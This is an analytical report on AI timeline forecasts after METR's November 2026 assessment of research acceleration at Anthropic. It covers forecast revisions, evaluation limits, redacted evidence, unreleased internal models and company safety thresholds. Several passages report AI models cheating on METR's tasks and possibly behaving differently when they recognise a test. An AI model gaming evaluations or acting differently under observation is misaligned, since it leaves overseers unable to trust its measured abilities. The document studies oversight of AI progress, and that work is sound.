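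In April 2026 the team moved its dates earlier again. In August, the AI Futures Project reported that its dates had moved only slightly earlier, but that better modelling and evidence had made it "somewhat more confident". Not all of the original authors expected such early dates. In mid-2026, Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gave AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

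### The update of November 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic came out on 5 November. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from it that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the team, had put the chance of a figure that high in November at less than 4%.

The team now focused on a milestone it calls the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. Everyone on the team now thought SAR was likely to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress much. Their estimates of the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028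 ranged from 35% to 65%.

They used several methods to get a date for SAR:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each ECI point adds to the speed of software research | July or December 2027 |
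| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI multiplies their work, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of a software explosion, if one occurs | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the simulated futures in the team's own model that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The second July date in the table assumes that AI contributed nothing meaningful a year earlier, and the December date relies on the staff reports. The last method gives a later date than February if the simulations must also match an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, because most of the simulations that reach 1.7 take less than six months to get there from 1.2.

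The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use data from the same company over the same year, and several depend on METR's estimate or on the staff reports that METR distrusts. If Anthropic's index overstates the recent pace, that one error makes several of the dates too early.

The last method also has a difficulty. When a model assigns a probability below 4% to something that then seems to happen, either the world is in one of the model's unusual futures, or the model or the measurement is wrong. Keeping only the futures that match explores the first possibility. Suppose, to simplify, that a forecaster had given 96% to a true acceleration of 1.2 and 4% to one of 1.7, and that METR's result was ten times as likely if the truth was 1.7. The forecaster should then raise the probability of 1.7 to about 29%, a large update that still leaves 1.2 more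 likely. The team had other evidence, such as the trend in automation, so its own probability for 1.7 could reasonably be higher. But METR said it would not be surprised by a total acceleration of only 1.3, and that uncertainty should make any date derived from 1.7 less certain too.

Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that they had written quickly and might have made modelling errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. They also looked for the reason their August forecast had been too slow and found no firm answer, so they can't easily tell whether their November forecast is too fast.

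The update put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Ten months earlier, the real world had lagged further behind the scenario on this measure than on any other. Some of the reversal is surely real, since the models of late 2026 are far better at research. But some of it may come from a change in measurement, because the team used its own estimate in the first comparison and METR's in the second.

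### An earlier survey on acceleration

Before METR had any data from inside Anthropic, it ran a pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (August 2025), in which 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters estimated the chance of a threefold speed-up before 2029. The specialists' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

The question was whether effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as extra compute, would grow as much within some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. When participants assumed that AI already did better than people at month-long research projects, the groups' medians moved to 20.5% and 18%. So the groups disagreed mostly about whether AI would become that capable, and much less about how that would affect AI progress.

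The specialists and superforecasters disagreed far more about the consequences for society. The specialists' median forecast was above 18% for each of four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5% for all four. A gap remained even when forecasters imagined a threefold or tenfold acceleration.

METR's twofold estimate leaves the question open, but it is closer to a threefold acceleration than it seems because the baselines differ. The survey compared progress with 2018 to 2024, while METR compared Anthropic's progress with March 2024 to October 2025, when AI was already improving faster. The best score on the Epoch index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before, so twice the later rate would be nearly four times the earlier one. This is only suggestive, since the index doesn't measure effective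 compute and METR's estimate covers only one company, but 8% now looks low.

The pilot had 18 participants, and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude, so the medians could easily have come out differently. It is more useful as a record of what informed people considered plausible fifteen months before METR's assessment.

### Who changed their minds

Christiano changed his forecast more than almost anyone. In 2023 he gave a 15% chance that AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a huge structure around the sun to collect its energy, would exist by 2030, and a 40% chance that it would by 2040. In November 2026 he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows development, as thezvi (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. He said the most obvious error in his past predictions was expecting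 much slower progress in AI. AI's results in mathematics and computer science research, and the reports from METR and Anthropic, had changed his mind in the previous two months.

BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports Christiano's view that AI drove more progress in mathematics during October than the previous decade had seen, and that machine learning could be next. He conceded that machine learning is messier and depends more on compute. In his Hinton Lectures, he also acknowledged that any number for an AI takeover is somebody's subjective opinion, because he has no quantitative model or set of similar past cases to draw on (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

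The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*. On thezvi, Mowshowitz gave SAR in 2027 somewhat less than an even chance. He thought many people were making an update they should have made months earlier. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* mentions that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

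Greenblatt's organisation, Redwood Research, has a better record on a different forecast. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI", roughly a system that matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave this about a 6% chance. The date has almost arrived, and no such system has appeared publicly. So a forecaster can be right that someone else's date is too early and still underestimate the speed of progress.

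Naam did not revise his view towards an imminent takeoff. By his calculation, agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates derived from the Epoch index are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI, and the original *AI 2027* scenario overstated real task lengths by a factor of more than 100. Naam notes that some gap was to be expected, because a specialist in a field may need only a tenth of the time that METR's generally skilled programmers take.

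A 33-fold error amounts to only about five doublings. If task lengths double every four months, those for real work will reach today's benchmark level in about 20 months. Naam's case therefore depends mostly on the slow growth he finds in OpenAI's figures.

### Whether the errors lean one way

Most of the technical milestones that forecasters got wrong came earlier than they expected. These include the MATH scores, the Olympiad gold, the chip controls and Diplomacy in Kokotajlo's story, and the acceleration at Anthropic. But the errors about mathematics share a cause. Language models turned out to be able to learn mathematical reasoning, and anyone who missed this would have gotten several questions wrong at once. The list therefore contains fewer independent errors than items, which makes it a weaker reason to move every forecast to an earlier date.

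Forecasts of AI's effects on the wider world have more often predicted change too early. AI propaganda didn't spread as Kokotajlo feared, and in 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ and train radiologists. This pattern fits Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between invention and adaptation. Revenue is an exception, since the leading companies' sales exceeded the prediction in *AI 2027*. A forecaster whose benchmark predictions were too slow therefore has some reason to expect new abilities sooner, but much less reason to expect their effects on society sooner.

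### Learning or noise

The AI Futures Project pushed its forecast dates back in December 2025, then brought them forward in April, August and November 2026. Other people's timelines also swung. Wiblin (2026) describes how they shortened after the first reasoning models and then, in the second half of 2025, lengthened beyond where they had started. Forecasts should change when new evidence comes in, so frequent revision is a fault only if the changes are too large or come too late.

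We can test whether a forecaster revises yes-or-no forecasts too much. If a forecaster starts at probability *p* and uses evidence well, the squares of all the later changes should add up, on average, to *p*(1 − *p*) by the time the answer is known. Someone who starts at 30% should expect a total of 0.21. Moving from 30% to 10% and then to 60% already gives 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29, with the question still open. This could happen once by bad luck, but a forecaster who regularly exceeds the expected total is reacting to noise.

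Nobody can apply this test properly to the AI Futures Project, because the team has changed its main milestone from superhuman coding to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and rebuilt its model. The team's forecasts would be easier to test if it also kept a few questions with fixed wording and published its probability for each one every quarter.

Another sign of poor updating is that outsiders can predict which way the next revision will go. The AI Impacts medians moved earlier in every survey after 2016, which suggests that researchers were slow to absorb what was happening, though four surveys is a small sample. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about November 2026. It is easy to say in hindsight, but if Anthropic's estimate of 1.5 was already public in September, an August forecast that treated 1.7 as nearly impossible should have changed before METR's report came out.

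### Selection and successful prophets

*AI 2027* reached a wide audience partly because Kokotajlo's 2021 story had proved so accurate. He wrote it for a workshop where other people also wrote imagined histories of AI, which hardly anybody mentions now. Luck alone is unlikely to explain his success, because he made several specific claims that few people were making in 2021. But his record is probably less remarkable than if he had been the only person to try.

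Complete lists of forecasts, chosen before anybody knew the outcomes, are more informative. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded all 69 of the predictions it made between 2018 and 2025 and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It gave no probabilities for these predictions, so it is hard to say whether a hit rate of 48% is good. That rate would be excellent if most people had given the claims a 10% chance, and poor if most people had thought them nearly certain.

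*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) scores Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, which expected AGI by 2027. Of the essay's eight major predictions, it rates three as on track and one, that openly available models would fade, as clearly wrong. It leaves the other four undecided two years after the essay appeared.

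## Whether a takeoff could be seen from outside as it began

In August 2026, Kokotajlo judged it very unlikely that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. Anthropic already had a higher figure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the company's risk report that month put its speed-up at slightly less than two. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, and Anthropic thought its own was more likely too high than too low. Still, Kokotajlo seems to have been wrong mostly about how much AI was already speeding up progress. The public version of the report said only that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

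A takeoff could surprise people even if every trend held, because they didn't know how capable AI already was. Tests may fail to measure the best models, and companies may keep those models and the evidence about them private.

### Tests that run out

METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable, because only 5 of the 228 tasks in its suite take a person that long. If a model would succeed at half of all such tasks, and each of the five is a coin toss, it has a 19% chance of solving at least four and the same chance of solving at most one. The same model could therefore score very high or very low, depending on which five tasks METR happened to include.

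Adding longer tasks takes a lot of expert labour, because METR has to measure how long each one takes a person. Fifty tasks of a working month each would need more than four years of labour, even with only one person per task. At the doubling times METR has measured, models would go from a 16-hour horizon to a month-long one in ten months to two years, and the new tasks would then be too short as well.

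Cheating makes the results even harder to interpret. METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model had cheated. The estimate is lower if those runs count as failures than if they count as successes, but neither method is clearly right, because a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly. The highest figure is about four and a half doublings above the lowest, which is equivalent to thirteen months of progress at the fastest pace METR has measured, or two and a half years at the slowest.

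Anthropic had the same problem with its own tests. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because models had nearly reached the top score on its best task-based evaluations. METR has since moved to longer tasks, but according to the full title of Kinniment and colleagues' November update, the relevant abilities "are getting harder to measure".

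It is much easier for a test to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one, even when models score far below the test's maximum. A model that breaks into a practice network has shown that it can, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or have been given too little time, a poor prompt or the wrong software. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed that the software alone can make a large difference. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

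How much we can learn when a model fails a test depends on how good the test is. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability. If your test would detect the ability 95% of the time when it is present, a failure lowers the probability to about 5%. If the test would detect it only half the time, a failure lowers the probability only to one in three. Outsiders more often have the weaker kind of test, partly because they can't spend as much. Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, estimates that AI companies use about 10,000 times as much compute to run their models as the public does. This is a loose guess, but a much smaller difference would also matter.

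### The models that companies keep inside

METR argues, based partly on unreleased models, that Anthropic's progress has sped up rather than just jumped once with Claude Mythos. As thezvi reads METR's chart, the released models alone can't show which happened.

It takes time to tell a one-time jump from an acceleration. Suppose a company's index score has been rising by 15 points a year. In one case it jumps by 7 points, then keeps rising at the old rate. In the other, the rate itself increases to 29 points a year. After six months the total gain is 14.5 points in both cases. After a year the gains are 22 and 29 points, a clear difference if the company has released enough models to show it. Outsiders who have to wait for those releases get the deciding data late.

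The contrast between released and unreleased models is probably less sharp than thezvi's reading implies. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos fits well if the slope also becomes 1.63 times as steep. Two of the unreleased results have the same dates as released models and are only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, so on those dates the released models were about three weeks behind at the new rate of progress.

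The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, goes further, arguing that Anthropic's acceleration is visible in the ordinary Epoch index even without unreleased models. In this account, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Since each company sped up once, Anthropic's acceleration may be the same change a year later, with AI's help in research playing a smaller part than METR thinks. The data are too sparse to rule this out. A one-off change of method would leave the new slope constant, whereas a strengthening feedback loop would make it steeper, so the next year or so should show which explanation is right, though someone with access to unreleased models would find out first.

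A short delay between finishing a model and releasing it could hide much more progress during an intelligence explosion than it does now. In the earlier example with *r* at 2, ten doublings of software efficiency take 20 months, and the last five take only about three. If the company released each model three months after finishing it, then at the end of the tenth doubling its newest public model would use software about 32 times less efficient than its newest internal one. Today the same delay would hide roughly one doubling or less.

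### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and their agreement let Anthropic remove any information that wasn't already public. METR's only protection was the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the removed information, which they did. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. thezvi notes that this included the analysis of bottlenecks, which is what a forecaster would most want to read. In a few cases, Anthropic had also withheld information from METR because it considered it too sensitive to share.

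Anthropic told METR that it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He cited commercial sensitivity and said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. That worry is reasonable, since any competitor could use a list of the methods that worked. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and outsiders can't judge whether a given redaction was made for safety or business reasons.

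As a result, METR wrote, the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal for questions this important. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the redactions also limited how precisely METR could state its estimates, and that members of its team partly disagreed with each other. Readers therefore can't tell who had the better argument.

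The hidden evidence might leave a reader less certain about acceleration. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine them. However, thezvi takes METR to be implying that the hidden evidence strengthens the case for acceleration.

Secrecy also distorts the argument with the sceptics. Naam relies on figures from OpenAI and Google and says he makes little use of Anthropic's because the company hasn't published equally detailed data. The strongest evidence for acceleration comes from Anthropic and the strongest evidence against it from OpenAI and Google, so both sides could be right about the companies they describe.

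### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Alongside the assessment, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The public version of the August report was accurate but left readers poorly informed. The private version added to its estimate that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", as Brinsa reports, but the public version did not mention this possibility. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The measurements are too uncertain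 for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to matter in practice, so a report that states only whether the speed-up is above or below two omits the important information, which is how close it is to two.

Cotra went further than the review. In a comment on the later assessment, quoted by thezvi, she said it looked to her as if Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

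In May, METR had made a different complaint, that Anthropic's February report gave inadequate evidence for its conclusion. The report rated as very low the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, but would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had only had the report's evidence. Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. There were no redactions that Anthropic wanted METR to comment on, though the report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

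Evidence from outside the report reassured METR in May. METR had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and after the model's release nobody had publicly reported that it had automated a key field of research. The public has neither kind of evidence for a model that stays inside the company. By the summer, METR still considered the risk low, but outsiders had fewer ways to confirm this.

### Published metrics

One proposed remedy is for companies to report regularly how much of their research AI does. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose a set of 14 metrics, because benchmarks may not reflect what happens in real research. Any one of these metrics can change for reasons that have nothing to do with a takeoff, as four of them illustrate:

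| Metric | Likely effect of automation | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, instead of pay | It rises | Chips become more expensive |
| Number of researchers | It grows more slowly or falls | The company runs short of money |
| How researchers spend their time | They do less research and check more of AI's work | Managers introduce stricter checks |
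| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | It rises | Staff become careless |

The paper proposes reading the metrics together. If the share of spending on capital rises while the number of researchers falls and progress continues, rising chip prices are a poor explanation for all three. Companies may not want competitors to see such figures, so the paper suggests that governments collect some of them confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals. Totals would protect trade secrets but could hide a takeoff that began in only one company.

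Outside researchers can already estimate headcount and compute use from public sources, but a software explosion could happen on chips that a company already owns, so a count of data centres might show nothing unusual. Companies can also publish an accurate number that means less than it seems to. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic warned that its eightfold increase in code per engineer "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

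OpenAI favours a different measure, perplexity, which is based on a model's prediction error. A model with a perplexity of 7 is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among seven equally likely options. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI proposes basing shared safety standards on perplexity, alongside other evaluations, and has published how its own models have improved on it.

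Unlike most benchmarks, this measure has no ceiling that models are about to hit. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that it is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) ("OpenAI proposes limits and safeguards for superintelligence"). Reasoning models brought the largest known acceleration of recent years, so perplexity would have missed much of it. Outsiders also can't verify the published values, because they come from OpenAI's internal code.

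AI companies also have trouble seeing what happens inside other AI companies. OpenAI writes that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. A takeoff could therefore begin at one company unnoticed by staff at the others, who are the outsiders best qualified to recognise it.

### Embedded evaluators and company thresholds

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company continuously instead of visiting for a few weeks. Anthropic has committed to having some, separately from METR's assessment, and McCandlish argues that the assessment shows why they are useful. METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times in 11 weeks as it received more information, which supports his argument, because a shorter visit could have ended with a confident and mistaken conclusion. Embedded evaluators could also see an acceleration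 as it happened, without waiting for a model's release.

But they could run into the same limits as METR. If the company controls what they may publish, the public will get a verdict without most of the evidence. thezvi wants Congress to read METR's full report and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic. This would at least bring the evidence to people with the power to act on it, but only after the fact, and only from companies that somebody already suspects. Outsiders would still be unable to see what was happening inside a company with no evaluators.

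Companies are supposed to act, or at least say so, when a model reaches a threshold they set in advance. If they announced each crossing, that might partly provide the fire alarm that Yudkowsky said was missing. OpenAI has made one such announcement, in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), which covers its evaluations for a "High" level of AI self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra reached that level and GPT-6.2 Sol did not, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI called Astra the first model at this level that it was deploying externally, which leaves open whether an unreleased model had reached it earlier.

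The company that sets a threshold can also change it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework that contains its thresholds in August, after an earlier model came close to the critical level for cyberattacks. A revision can be justified, since the first version of any such rule will have faults. But it makes ratings from different years hard to compare, and forecasters need that comparison to see how quickly AI is advancing.

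Some thresholds also come too late to serve as a warning. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework defined "High" self-improvement as help equivalent to giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. A model would reach the next level, "Critical", if it outperformed human research scientists, or if it led to a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace lasted for several months. A company that waited four months to confirm the faster pace would have made twenty months of progress, at the 2024 rate, before it could be sure it had reached the threshold.
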